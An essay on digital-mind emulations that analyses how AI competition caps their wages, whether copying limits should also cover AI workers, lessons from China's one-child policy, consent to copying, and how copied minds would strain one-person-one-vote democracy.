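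Emulations would need work that AI can't easily take over but that people want more of as AI gets cheaper. If the law required a lawyer of human origin to sign every contract, more contracts drafted by AI would mean more work for those lawyers, including emulations. A retired engineer's emulation might remember why a plant was built in an unusual way, which AI couldn't learn if nobody wrote it down. Some emulations might also work as test subjects. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, clinicians hope to use emulated brains for quick trials of psychiatric treatments, and an AI with a different kind of mind would be of little use there. That work might pay well but be horrible for the emulations.

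Regulation or a preference for human workers could also help emulations, if lawmakers and customers counted them as human. But the elasticity would probably rise over time, because AIs could learn from the emulations' work, such as the contracts they draft, and better work would give the AIs more to learn.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo derives the same ceiling for the whole economy. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work of a given kind. He defines AGI as the condition that α is finite, though possibly large, for every kind of work. He thinks enough computing could replace even the human touch of a good therapist, by providing a system that knows the patient perfectly and is never tired.

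He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and doing science. He suggests crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples of supplementary work. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because if only people did one of these tasks, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until firms found it worth automating.

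From then on, a worker earns what the computing that could replace her is worth:

*w* = *p* × α

where *p* is the value of a unit of computing. Workers choose the task with the highest α among those they can do, since that is where they save the most computing. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but it pays less than this, because otherwise firms would use computers for it.

Restrepo wrote about humans. If an emulation takes β units of computing to run, its rent is

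*p* × α − *p* × β = *p* × (α − β)

In the lawyer example, *p* is 1 dollar, α is 5 and β is 2, which gives a rent of 3 dollars. If chips become twice as cheap, the wage falls to 2.50 dollars and the running cost to 1 dollar, so the lawyer still earns two and a half times what she needs. If instead programmers get AI to do her work with one unit of computing, her wage falls to 1 dollar, which is less than the 2 dollars it costs to run her. Better AI software is therefore more dangerous to a limited population of emulations than cheaper hardware. Better emulation software would help them by lowering β.

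Restrepo also considers how fast wages would reach the ceiling. If the software exists but computers are scarce, firms automate gradually and each wage changes smoothly. If computers are plentiful but the software is missing, the wage for a task can stay high until somebody works out how to automate it, then drop suddenly. In the second case, the 100,000 lawyers could earn 20 dollars one month and 5 the next while they still have loans to repay.

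Restrepo's result for humans is partly hopeful. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages are higher than before AGI. He argues that if they were lower, a group of people could set up a zone without AGI and earn their old wages by working as before. This proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo notes that it fails if the zone also needs other finite inputs, because the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for them.

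Emulations couldn't escape the competition just by agreeing to buy only from each other. Each would still need $2 worth of computing an hour, and the owners of the machines could rent them out to AI firms instead. The arrangement would survive only if the emulations owned the machines and were willing to forgo the rent.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) describe Restrepo's predictions as being about a world with abundant computing. That is the assumption Barnett's work puts most in doubt, since he expects scarce land and energy to limit growth in the long run. But the ceiling on what an emulation can charge doesn't depend on abundance. If energy is scarce, *p* rises for AI workers and emulations alike, and an emulation still can't charge more than the AI that would replace it.

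### Emulations and AI agents in 2026

How much this matters depends on whether emulations or other AI workers arrive first. In his 1994 scenario, Hanson had emulations come first because designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. He said this was his impression from nine years of AI research and that many in the field disagreed. He wrote that the era of emulations would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost, and that many of the consequences he described might then no longer apply. In a footnote, he suggested that the hardware of the time might already be good enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, such as an AI contract lawyer.

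By late 2026 AI was far ahead of brain emulation. That September Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was running tens of thousands of AI agents inside its own laboratory. An agent is a program that carries out a many-step task with little supervision. Starting another agent means running the same model again, so these workers can already be copied in the way the literature on emulations imagines, although few of them could replace a whole person.

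The largest complete map of a brain, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly's. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the fly's brain and nerve cord. People still spend years checking and labelling such a map. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling one "remains out of reach".

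A wiring map is also a long way from a working mind. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company's "uploaded" fly works. Its engineers turn simulated taste and touch into activity in the model brain, then read a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body, out of more than a thousand in a real fly. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, move the legs. The engineers acknowledge that the model largely lacks internal states such as hunger and the ability to learn, which an emulated lawyer would need even to remember a new client's name.

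*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, an article in The Transmitter, describes an experiment by University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to the same kind of virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Training can make a body move convincingly with the wrong brain attached, so a walking fly is little evidence that its brain was copied accurately. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, told the same outlet that Eon's fly was not "a full blown copy".

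Larger projects have similar gaps. A simulation of a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. But the researchers built it from databases of cell types and typical connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. Stanford has announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, to be trained on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if it works, a model trained to predict recordings would be closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

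Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from an estimated 16,500 dollars in the first complete map, which was of a worm, to about 100 dollars in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, tracing a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and human neurons are much larger and harder to trace. They also report that no method can yet record every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, and that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

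The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That is less time than even an optimist expects the wiring map alone to take. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust thought mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and checking the map would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year's work on a report about emulation, estimates that about five years and 100 million dollars would now be enough. Like the Allen Institute, it expects a human emulation within decades.

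There might not be enough computers to run many human emulations either. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, enough to run between 1,000 and 100,000 emulations at normal speed if they did nothing else. The total has grown since that 2023 estimate, but a legal limit of 100,000 lawyers would hardly be needed yet. One company runs a comparable number of agents on a small part of the world's hardware, so an agent probably needs far less computing than an emulation would.

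If AI systems can do most jobs cheaply before the first human is emulated, a copying limit may never give emulations a high wage. The first emulated lawyer, for example, would start work in a market where the price of legal work was already 5 dollars, or 1 dollar.

### Whether a limit must cover AI workers too

Suppose first that AI workers have welfare. At a cost of 5 dollars, the limit gives 100,000 emulations a little more than they need, while the 1.5 million AI workers beside them earn only their running cost. At 1 dollar, 40 million AI workers are in that position. People who wanted to save digital minds from subsistence would have saved only the emulations. AI workers might live well on their running cost if engineers designed them to enjoy their work, but their welfare would then depend on their design rather than on the limit.

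A limit meant to protect minds from poverty would therefore have to cover every mind that could be poor. A single limit on both groups, say 100,000 workers in total, would bring the wage back to 20 dollars. But one AI worker is harder to define than one emulation. An emulation at normal speed does roughly one person's work, while a single AI model may answer thousands of clients at once, and it is unclear whether that makes it one mind or thousands. A government could instead ration computing, which inspectors can measure, but a small, efficient system might have as much welfare as a large one.

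Defining the limit by how engineers made the system would also leave a loophole. Hanson thought people might one day learn to split "partials" off an emulated mind. A firm could cut a lawyer's emulation down to the parts that draft contracts, claim the result was no longer an emulation, and copy it without a permit. Such a partial might still be able to suffer. A law meant to protect welfare would have to base the limit on what a system can feel.

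If the limit is meant to keep wages high, it would have to cover any program that can draft a contract, including programs that nobody thinks of as minds, because an AI that feels nothing undercuts an emulation just as effectively as one that suffers. A limit this broad would be very expensive. With AI workers at 1 dollar an hour, clients pay 40 million dollars an hour for legal work they value at 80 million, a gain of 40 million. If only 100,000 workers of any kind may exist, that gain falls to 2 million dollars an hour.

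If AI workers have no welfare, it is much cheaper to let them multiply and give some of the proceeds to the emulations. Paying 100,000 emulations 20 dollars an hour each costs 2 million dollars an hour. A tax of 5.6 cents on each hour of AI work would raise this amount. It would leave about 36 million AI workers in use and cost clients about 2.1 million dollars an hour. The emulations would have the same income as under the strictest limit, without having to work.

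Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing after AGI either through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. The second approach might suit emulations better, because they mostly need computing. A government could give each emulation a permanent claim on enough computing to run, whatever its price.

Emulations would still need a limit on their own copying, because an unlimited number of new recipients would exhaust the fund, as it would exhaust a basic income. The limit needn't cover AI workers, since a system without well-being has no claim on the fund.

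Nobody knows which of the two cases is true. The main argument that emulations would be conscious is that they carry out the same computations as a brain, which doesn't settle whether AI workers built in other ways would be conscious too. If a government taxed AI workers to support emulations, wrongly assuming that the workers weren't conscious, it would be keeping 100,000 minds in comfort while 36 million others earned only enough to keep running.

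## China's one-child policy and the freedom to copy oneself

A copying limit would stop minds from doing something they may badly want to do, whatever its effect on pay. The largest human precedent is in China, where the state limited most couples to one child for 35 years. Its leaders wanted to make income per head grow faster.

### How the state limited births

In the early 1970s, before the one-child policy, Chinese officials began a campaign to limit births with the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Women had to wait until after 25 to marry in the city and after 23 in the countryside, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Feng and Cai, 2015). Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have two children in the city or three in the countryside. Birth-planning workers in every village and urban workplace kept records of each woman's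 births, contraception and even menstrual cycles. They pressed women who became pregnant without permission to have abortions, and warned families that an unauthorised baby would not get the household registration it needed for ration coupons and school.

The leaders then decided that two children were too many. In 1979 the missile scientist Song Jian presented computer projections of China's population. His group claimed that the population, then nearly a billion, should fall to 700 million or fewer by about 2080, and that this would require women to average close to one child. Whyte and colleagues call these claims pseudo-scientific. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) says that the prestige of defence scientists helped Song defeat the more cautious social scientists. The Communist Party announced the one-child policy in an open letter to its members in September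 1980.

*Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes the rewards and penalties that local governments used. Parents who stopped at one child could get an allowance until the child was 14, and easier access to schools, jobs, health care and housing. Parents who had more could lose 10 to 20 per cent of their wages for three to 14 years, and state schools could turn the extra child away. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions.

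Many people resisted the one-child policy, especially in the countryside, where families needed children to work the land. From 1984 the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. But in 1991 it made local officials' promotions depend on meeting birth targets, and officials who missed them could lose their posts even if they had done well otherwise. The government raised the limit to two children in 2015 and three in 2021, and it now pays subsidies to parents.

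### How many births the policy prevented

The Chinese government says that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this figure to a study that the family planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it forward. On this line, China would have had 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, but it had 15.6. The gaps since 1970 added up to 338 million births. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the effects of the 1970s campaign.

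A straight-line projection is a poor guide, because birth rates were falling in most developing countries. Whyte and colleagues looked at 16 countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits. By 1998 these countries averaged 22 births per thousand people, so comparing China with them instead removes about half of that year's gap. China's economy also grew much faster than theirs, which would probably have reduced births further.

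China's fertility rate fell from close to six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70 per cent of the fall up to 2015 came before the one-child policy. The policy could still have had a substantial effect, because births might have risen again without it.

Gietel-Basten and colleagues estimated what would have happened without each policy by constructing a "synthetic China", an average of other countries weighted to resemble China in births, life expectancy, income and schooling before the policy began. For the 1970s campaign, the main countries were India, Jordan, Thailand and Ireland, and the comparison suggests that the campaign reduced China's population by about 85 million. For the one-child policy, South Korea made up three-quarters of the average, and the comparison shows no statistically significant effect.

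South Korea was richer than China and had a very thorough family planning programme. The comparison therefore suggests that China could have matched South Korea's fall in births without the one-child rule, provided it kept its earlier policy. In *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, Goodkind (2019) disagrees with Gietel-Basten and colleagues largely about which countries make a fair comparison. Projections based on other countries, including Vietnam, which had a two-child programme, suggest that China would have had 360 to 520 million more people by 2015 without any of its birth limits. *Is China's Low Fertility Rate Caused by the Population Control Policy?* puts the number of births prevented between 1971 and 2016 at 164 to 268 million, but finds little effect on the birth rate in the long run.

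The evidence that compulsion reduced births in the 1970s is fairly good. Guo and colleagues cite two studies, which attribute about half and about 30 per cent of that decade's fall to the campaign. The additional effect of the one-child rule could be anything from almost nothing to several hundred million people, depending on how quickly parents would have chosen smaller families anyway. By 2022, seven years after the rule ended, annual births had dropped below 10 million. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the cost of raising children, the unequal burden on women and the habit of having one child.

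Chinese parents wanted fewer children as they grew richer, which helped the government limit births. A government that limited copying would have no such help, because backers want more copies whenever the wage is above the running cost. Nearly all of the reduction in copying would therefore come from the limit itself, so the effects of imposing and repealing it would be easier to measure than those of the one-child policy.

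### Spending on each child

Parents with fewer children might spend more on each, which would be a reason to limit births even if wages didn't change. Rosenzweig and Zhang (2006), in *Do Population Control Policies Induce More Human Capital Investment?*, tested this by studying twins in one area of China. Parents choose how many children to have, so large and small families differ in many ways besides size, but twins arrive by chance. Officials enforced the one-child rule strictly in the area's cities, so a couple whose first birth was twins had one more child than their neighbours without choosing to.

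Twins are also lighter at birth than other babies, and lighter babies tend to do worse at school. The parents in the survey spent more on their heavier children, so an older child with twin siblings loses some of the family's money to the extra child but gets some back because the twins are lighter. Earlier studies looked only at the older children and found little or no harm from an extra sibling. After adjusting for birthweight, Rosenzweig and Zhang found that an extra child reduced the grades, progress at school and expected college attendance of every child in the family. Parents also rated the children's health as worse, although the children were no shorter or thinner.

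Rosenzweig and Zhang nevertheless concluded that the policy had contributed only modestly to education, because it had reduced the number of children only slightly. *Rationed Fertility* gives another reason to expect small gains. Parents forced to have fewer children than they want are worse off, as if they had lost income, and so may spend less on the children they have. Copies need no schooling, so gains in education are not a reason to limit their number.

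### What the coercion cost

Officials enforcing the policy forced some women to end wanted pregnancies. In 1979 and 1980 the anthropologist Steven Mosher saw officials in a Guangdong village confine dozens of pregnant women, some for weeks, while pressing them to agree to abortions. In 2012 officials forced a woman who was seven months pregnant to have an abortion.

Other effects took longer to appear. Many parents wanted a son, and some aborted or neglected daughters to get one. According to a study that Guo and colleagues cite, the 1970s campaign alone led to hundreds of thousands of missing girls. Parents hid unauthorised children from the authorities. Couples whose only child died were often too old to have another. People who raised their families during the 1970s campaign were more likely to be depressed in old age and saw less of their children. There were some benefits too, as women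 with fewer children were more likely to have jobs and become managers.

Even if the leaders were right that fewer births would make China richer, they could have lowered the birth rate with less coercion. Whyte and colleagues cite a 1985 study that found a two-child limit with long gaps between births could have brought China to, or near, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. Taiwan, South Korea and other East Asian neighbours reached even lower birth rates through economic growth and voluntary programmes.

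The way the government enforced its targets made the abuses worse. An official who could lose his post over a few extra births had a strong reason to force women into abortions. If inspectors' careers depended on keeping the number of lawyers at exactly 100,000, they would have a similar reason to delete any surplus copies, even those that had been running for years. The target might also be wrong. The limit of 100,000 lawyers gives a wage of 20 dollars an hour only under an invented demand curve. A real government would have to estimate the curve, and its estimate could be as unreliable as Song's figure of 700 million.

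Preventing a copy from being made is much less violent than forcing an abortion, because an inspector can refuse a licence without touching anybody. This is the strongest reason to think a copying limit could be more acceptable than the one-child policy, but it applies only before the copy starts running. Deleting a running copy against its will would be at least as bad as a forced abortion, and most people would call it killing.

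Inspecting private computers would also be more intrusive than it sounds, because an emulation's computer is its brain. A capable mind might create another mind inside its own thoughts, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that regulators may need to monitor those thoughts to stop it from abusing the minds it creates. Those regulators would know far more about a mind than Chinese birth-planning workers knew about the women whose menstrual cycles they tracked.

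### The baby-machine argument

Shulman and Bostrom admit that limits on copying would infringe reproductive liberty if governments applied them to humans. But humans can't copy themselves, so Shulman and Bostrom think the fair comparison is with humans who could. Their argument starts from two principles of non-discrimination, under which beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. So a rule for digital minds is fair if we would accept it for humans in the same position.

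Their thought experiment about babies made from garden debris puts humans in that position, and they expect that societies would restrict births. They argue that if such restrictions would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds. In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman compared these restrictions to campaign finance laws, which may limit how billionaires use their freedom of speech because billionaires can reach so many more people than everyone else can.

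This is a good answer to the charge that any limit on copying discriminates against digital minds, but it is less convincing as an argument that the limit is right. Shulman and Bostrom predict what societies would do, and societies sometimes restrict births wrongly, as China did. The justification for a limit has to come from the harm that unlimited births would cause.

In the thought experiment, that harm is the cost to the public of children whose parents can't support them. This justifies making parents pay, for example through a bond, but it doesn't justify limiting children who would cost the public nothing. An emulated lawyer who earns $2 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run needs no welfare. To defend a limit that keeps wages at $20 an hour, Shulman and Bostrom would need to add that people would also restrict births to protect other workers' pay. People might do so if the machine produced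 millions of trained adults each month, but we don't normally tell couples not to have a child because the child might grow up to lower plumbers' wages.

The comparison also counts against very strict limits. A society with baby machines would presumably still let everybody have a child or two. But if the law allows only 100,000 emulated lawyers, and none of them has to die, places may never open up and most emulations could never copy themselves.

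An equal allowance for each mind might be fairer, but it would have to be small. Two children per couple keep a human population roughly steady because they replace parents who eventually die. A digital mind can copy itself without a partner, and neither it nor the copy has to die. If 1,000 emulated lawyers and all their descendants are each allowed two copies, and make them within a month of starting work, there are more than 16 million of them after thirteen months. If each is allowed only one copy, their number grows by 1,000 a month and takes more than eight years to reach 100,000. A one-copy limit would let every mind reproduce once and still give the government years to adjust the rule.

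### Is copying oneself having a child?

People defend reproductive freedom partly because governments shouldn't control women's bodies, and because raising a child is one of the most important things many people do. Parents may also want a family to carry on their name, faith or way of life. An emulation can copy itself without a pregnancy, and it doesn't raise the copy, which is an adult from the start. So the reasons for protecting copying are weaker, though a mind might still care deeply about having a companion who shares her whole past, or about leaving successors.

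The copy might instead be another instance of the same person, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom leave open. A copying limit would then be more like a limit on how many hours someone may work, or how many places she may be in at once. The state limits working hours, but it would need a stronger reason to stop a person from surviving. Shulman and Bostrom think moving to another computer can satisfy a mind's interest in survival. A limit on running copies wouldn't threaten that interest if the law let each mind keep a saved backup and start it when the running instance was destroyed.

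For an employer or a lender, making a copy is a business investment. Most of the copying that pushes wages down would be of this kind, and a firm could hardly invoke reproductive liberty to oppose limits on it. Governments already regulate businesses much more freely than families, for example by licensing taxis and limiting fishing.

One act of copying can fit all of these descriptions. A lawyer might make a copy because she wants a sister, hopes to outlive an accident and expects a share of the copy's wages. The law could tell the cases apart by who gets the money. If the maker provides for the copy and takes nothing back, she is acting more like a parent, and the state should interfere less. If she or her backer collects part of the copy's wages, the state can treat the copy as a commercial venture and require a licence. Some people would disguise business copies as relatives, so the rule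 would also have to cover gifts and loans between makers and their copies.

### Does a right to children include any number of them?

In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people have no right to more than one child when larger families would seriously harm others. She thinks having one child satisfies the basic interest in being a parent. She concludes that the state may discourage a second child with measures such as fines, but may not force people to have abortions or be sterilised.

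One objection to Conly's argument is that a second or third child can matter as much to its parents as the first. For members of some religious communities, a large family is part of a good life. Whether this defeats her argument depends on how much harm additional children do. Her main concern is the environmental damage from a growing population, for which nobody is compensated.

Copying is different because it affects other workers through prices. In the lawyer example, the first extra copy costs the thousand existing lawyers about 100 dollars an hour in total, which their clients save. We don't usually think that a new restaurant wrongs the old ones by competing with them. Conly's argument therefore supports limiting copying only if low wages do serious harm, for example because copies can't live well on wages that only cover their running cost. A shortage of energy would strengthen her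 argument, because copies would then also compete for something they need to live.

### Who would be wronged

A limit on copying can't wrong a copy that never exists, though the world might still be worse without it. Those who wanted to make the copy have a complaint, as do backers who lost a profit and clients who pay more for contracts. Of these, only the would-be maker could claim that the limit violated an important personal freedom.

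Refusing to restart a paused mind is much more like leaving a patient in a coma than like preventing a birth. Suppose an employer pauses a lawyer who has lived for ten years, and a new limit then prevents anyone from restarting her. She already exists, at least as a stored file, and she had plans that depended on waking up. A fair limit should therefore give paused minds places before it allows new copies. If a limit of 100,000 lawyers took effect when 10 million were at work, 9.9 million would have to wait for a place. Running them slowly would wrong them less than keeping them switched off.

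### Consent and the compliant worker

Consent offers little protection if, as Bostrom and Shulman fear, one unusually compliant mind can be copied into a whole underclass of workers. That would weaken the case against interfering when a mind freely agrees to be copied and the copies freely agree to work.

An employer could even get consent from a mind that would almost always refuse, by copying it and asking repeatedly. Suppose a lawyer would refuse a bad contract 999 times out of 1,000, depending on how the recruiter worded the offer and what she was thinking about. A recruiter who could restart her from the same saved state and try a thousand versions of the offer would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. He could then delete the others and copy only the lawyer who agreed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experimenters could use exact copies in this way to find a mind's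 weaknesses and then exploit them in its whole clan.

An AI company could also design minds to agree to limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to choosing a child's personality through genetic engineering, which many people would find disturbing even if the child turned out happy. But they note that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, while parents can leave a child's preferences to nature. They add that an engineered child might have suppressed desires that conflict with the ones its parents chose, but a designer might be able to avoid such conflicts in a digital mind. These points apply less to emulations, which start with a human personality that an engineer would have to override.

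A copying limit addresses part of this problem. If every new copy needs a licence, a recruiter can't start a thousand copies to get one to sign. But if only the total number of lawyers is limited, copies of the most compliant lawyer could still fill all 100,000 places, so the size of each clan should be limited too. If a thousand lawyers could each have a clan of up to 100 members, there would still be at most 100,000 lawyers, but no single lawyer's attitude to work would decide the conditions for the others.

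The compliant lawyer may object that the law punishes her for being easy to please. If her copies enjoy their work, it is hard to say that employers exploit them just because they ask for little. But the law would treat her clan like any other, and she would still earn more than she would without a limit. Societies already restrict some agreements between willing adults, such as selling a kidney or working below the minimum wage, partly because one person's willingness worsens the terms for everyone else. Copying makes this reason much stronger, since without a limit one willing lawyer could take every client.

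### Being copied against one's will

A limit on copying can also protect a mind's control over its own copies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or murder digital minds inside a single computer without anyone outside noticing. They write that pirating such a mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, and they suggest services for digital minds like those that protect children from abuse.

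A cap on the number of digital minds would not by itself stop anyone from copying an unwilling mind. An employer with a spare permit could use it to copy a stolen file. Preventing this requires a rule that minds can be copied only with their consent, which would be worth having even if copying were otherwise unlimited. Consent alone would not protect wages, because copies of a few willing lawyers could still supply every client.

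Combining the two rules makes both easier to enforce. If each licence names one copy and records that its original agreed, an inspector who finds a copy without a licence knows at once that something is wrong. Without licences, the inspector would have to find out how each of 10 million lawyers was made, perhaps by asking the copies, whose owner could have altered their memories.

The cap makes copies more profitable to steal as well as to own, because a thief could collect the rent on every stolen lawyer. A government that limits copying would therefore have to spend more on protecting minds from thieves. It could also make stolen copies worth much less by requiring clients to check for a licence before hiring a lawyer.

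Inspectors would also need to decide what to do with the stolen copies they found. In China, officials threatened to deny unauthorised children registration and schooling. Like those children, a stolen copy has done nothing wrong, and deleting it would add to the harm done to it. The government could instead give each stolen copy its own licence, make the thief pay for it, and issue that many fewer new licences to keep the total the same.

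## Copied voters and one person, one vote

If an emulation counts as a person, it presumably gets a vote. Copying would then affect elections as well as wages, because the electorate could double overnight. In a Less Wrong discussion called *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers what should happen to democracy if minds could be copied.

### An election won by copying

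Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and one of them is an emulation who wants to be mayor. The law gives every running copy a vote. The polls are open for ten hours, and she runs 1,001 copies of herself while they are open. At 2 dollars an hour each, the copies cost her 20,020 dollars. Even if everyone else votes against her, she wins by 1,002 votes to 999.

She could do it for much less by running each copy for ten minutes, long enough to fill in its ballot. Each copy would then cost 33 cents, so 1,001 of them would cost about 334 dollars. If the other voters were almost evenly split, a few copies would be enough.

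Suppose both candidates are emulations. If the office is worth a million dollars to each, and both pay for their copies whether they win or lose, auction theory predicts that together they will spend about a million dollars on average. In a town of 1,000 voters, that would be enough to run 50,000 copies all day.

A voter who copies herself to gain votes depends on the copies voting as she does. Copies made shortly before the election would, because they remember deciding how to vote. Copies that live longer may come to disagree with her, especially about money. An original who lives on her investments might prefer cheap contracts, while a copy that is still paying for its hardware wants higher fees.

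### The trilemma

Bostrom and colleagues argue that copying leaves a democracy with three options:

- It can deny some persons an equal vote, including digital minds that think and feel just as humans do.
- It can limit the making of new persons who would qualify to vote.
- It can let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for extra voters.

Letting people buy voters wastes money, as in the mayor's race, and takes influence away from anyone who can't or won't pay. The price might also fall well below 20 dollars a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people could design cheaper minds that share their political views and barely meet the conditions for voting. If such a mind cost 2 cents an hour to run, 1,001 of them would cost about 200 dollars for the day.

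A country might try to avoid the problem by giving no digital mind a vote. Bostrom and colleagues say some digital minds might get the vote anyway, either because humans think it morally right or because a large and capable population of digital minds has enough political influence to win it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans in this way would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They think a mind very unlike ours might reasonably have different rights, but that this argument doesn't work for emulations. But they also warn that equal votes would let an enormous majority of digital minds control welfare payments and the property system.

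Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

### Dividing votes within a clan

One alternative to one person, one vote is to make votes hereditary. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving votes to today's voters and to their existing children when they grow up. Anyone who later makes a copy would split her vote with it, so her clan's voting power would stay the same. The would-be mayor and her 1,001 copies would share one vote. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed the same rule, and noted that the political balance would then change only when somebody changed their mind.

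Bostrom and colleagues would apply the rule to biological children as well, which would make human votes very unequal. Suppose parents' votes eventually pass to their children. If a couple has nine children, as Hutterite couples did on average, each child gets two-ninths of a vote. If those children marry into similar families and also have nine children each, the grandchildren get about a twentieth of a vote. In families that have one child in each generation, a grandchild gets four votes.

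Splitting one vote among all of a person's copies could also let others dilute that person's vote. If a thief stole a digital lawyer's file and ran 999 copies of her, she would have only a thousandth of a vote, unless the law ignored copies she hadn't agreed to.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever creates duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. As with limits on births, they ask what we would accept for humans who could duplicate themselves. But it isn't always clear who the creator is. If a company starts the copies, it has no vote to share, and the copies get none. If the law treats the original as the creator, she loses most of her vote because of the company's decision.

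### What divided votes do to pay

Divided votes stop people from buying elections, but they don't stop copying for profit. Suppose 1,000 emulated lawyers live among a million human voters, and each lawyer starts with one vote. If nothing limits copying and clans divide their votes, the figures change like this:

| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage (dollars) | Average votes per lawyer | Lawyers' share of the population | Lawyers' share of the votes |
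|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1/100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1.6 million | 5 | 1/1,600 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 2 | 1/10,000 | 91% | 0.1% |

By the end, nine out of ten inhabitants are copied lawyers earning 2 dollars an hour, and together they have a thousandth of the votes. A law that guaranteed them free time or banned running them in misery would need support from humans, many of whom benefit from cheap contracts. Striking wouldn't help much either, since a backer can replace a striker with another copy from the same file.

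If each copy had a full vote, the copies themselves could pass laws limiting copying, but they might not want to. Competition favours clans of copies who accept low pay, so most voters might be copies of one woman who finds 5 dollars an hour acceptable. Her clan would then also govern everyone else.

### Weighting votes by speed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests giving more voting power to emulations that run faster. He concludes that one vote per emulation "works badly", while speed-weighted voting seems feasible but needs intrusive monitoring. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate city politics, with high lobbying costs.

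Weighting each mind's vote by its speed prevents one cheap way of multiplying votes. A thousand copies running at a thousandth of normal speed cost 2 dollars an hour together, the same as one copy at normal speed. They would have a thousand votes if each mind had one, but weighting by speed gives them one vote in total.

Weighting votes by speed doesn't stop the would-be mayor, because her 1,001 copies run at normal speed. The government could use each mind's average speed over the past year instead. She would then have to run the copies all year, which would cost 17.5 million dollars, but a rich candidate could still pay that. Bostrom and colleagues object that the weights favour minds that can afford to run fast or whose jobs require it. If a typical office emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, as Hanson expects, it would have a thousand times as many votes.

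One argument for giving faster minds more voting power is that, as a commenter in *Ideas wanted* pointed out, a mind running at ten times normal speed experiences a four-year term as forty years. Another commenter replied that if emulations can buy speed, this rule would roughly mean more power for the rich.

To weight votes by speed, officials would have to know how fast every digital mind was running. They would need to inspect much the same computers to enforce a copying limit, so a government that could run speed-weighted elections could probably limit copying and keep equal votes instead.

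### Votes for illegal copies

Bostrom and Shulman would allow the law to give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than otherwise similar minds. This would reduce the incentive to make such copies and limit the damage if someone did. But it would penalize copies that have done nothing wrong, some of which might have lived ordinary lives for years before inspectors discovered how they were made. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* thought that withholding rights from illegal copies would amount to slavery. Another expected governments to suppress illegal copies brutally to avoid granting them full rights.

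Someone else in the discussion proposed transferring the maker's rights and property to the illegal copy. Another participant asked what would happen if somebody made a hundred copies before getting caught, since a hundredth of a person's property might be too little for each copy to live on.

A government could protect elections without creating a permanent lower class by making illegal copies wait for a full vote. It could admit them to the electorate gradually, issuing one fewer licence for a new copy for each illegal copy it admits. This would work only if illegal copies were fairly rare.

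### Equal votes under a copying limit

If copying is limited, every copy can have a full vote. If there are 100,000 places for lawyers and no clan may hold more than 100 of them, no clan has more than 0.1 per cent of the lawyers' votes. The would-be mayor can't get licences for 1,001 copies.

The limit would have to count minds as well as running time. If it counted only running time, the owner of one permit could run a thousand voters at a thousandth of normal speed.

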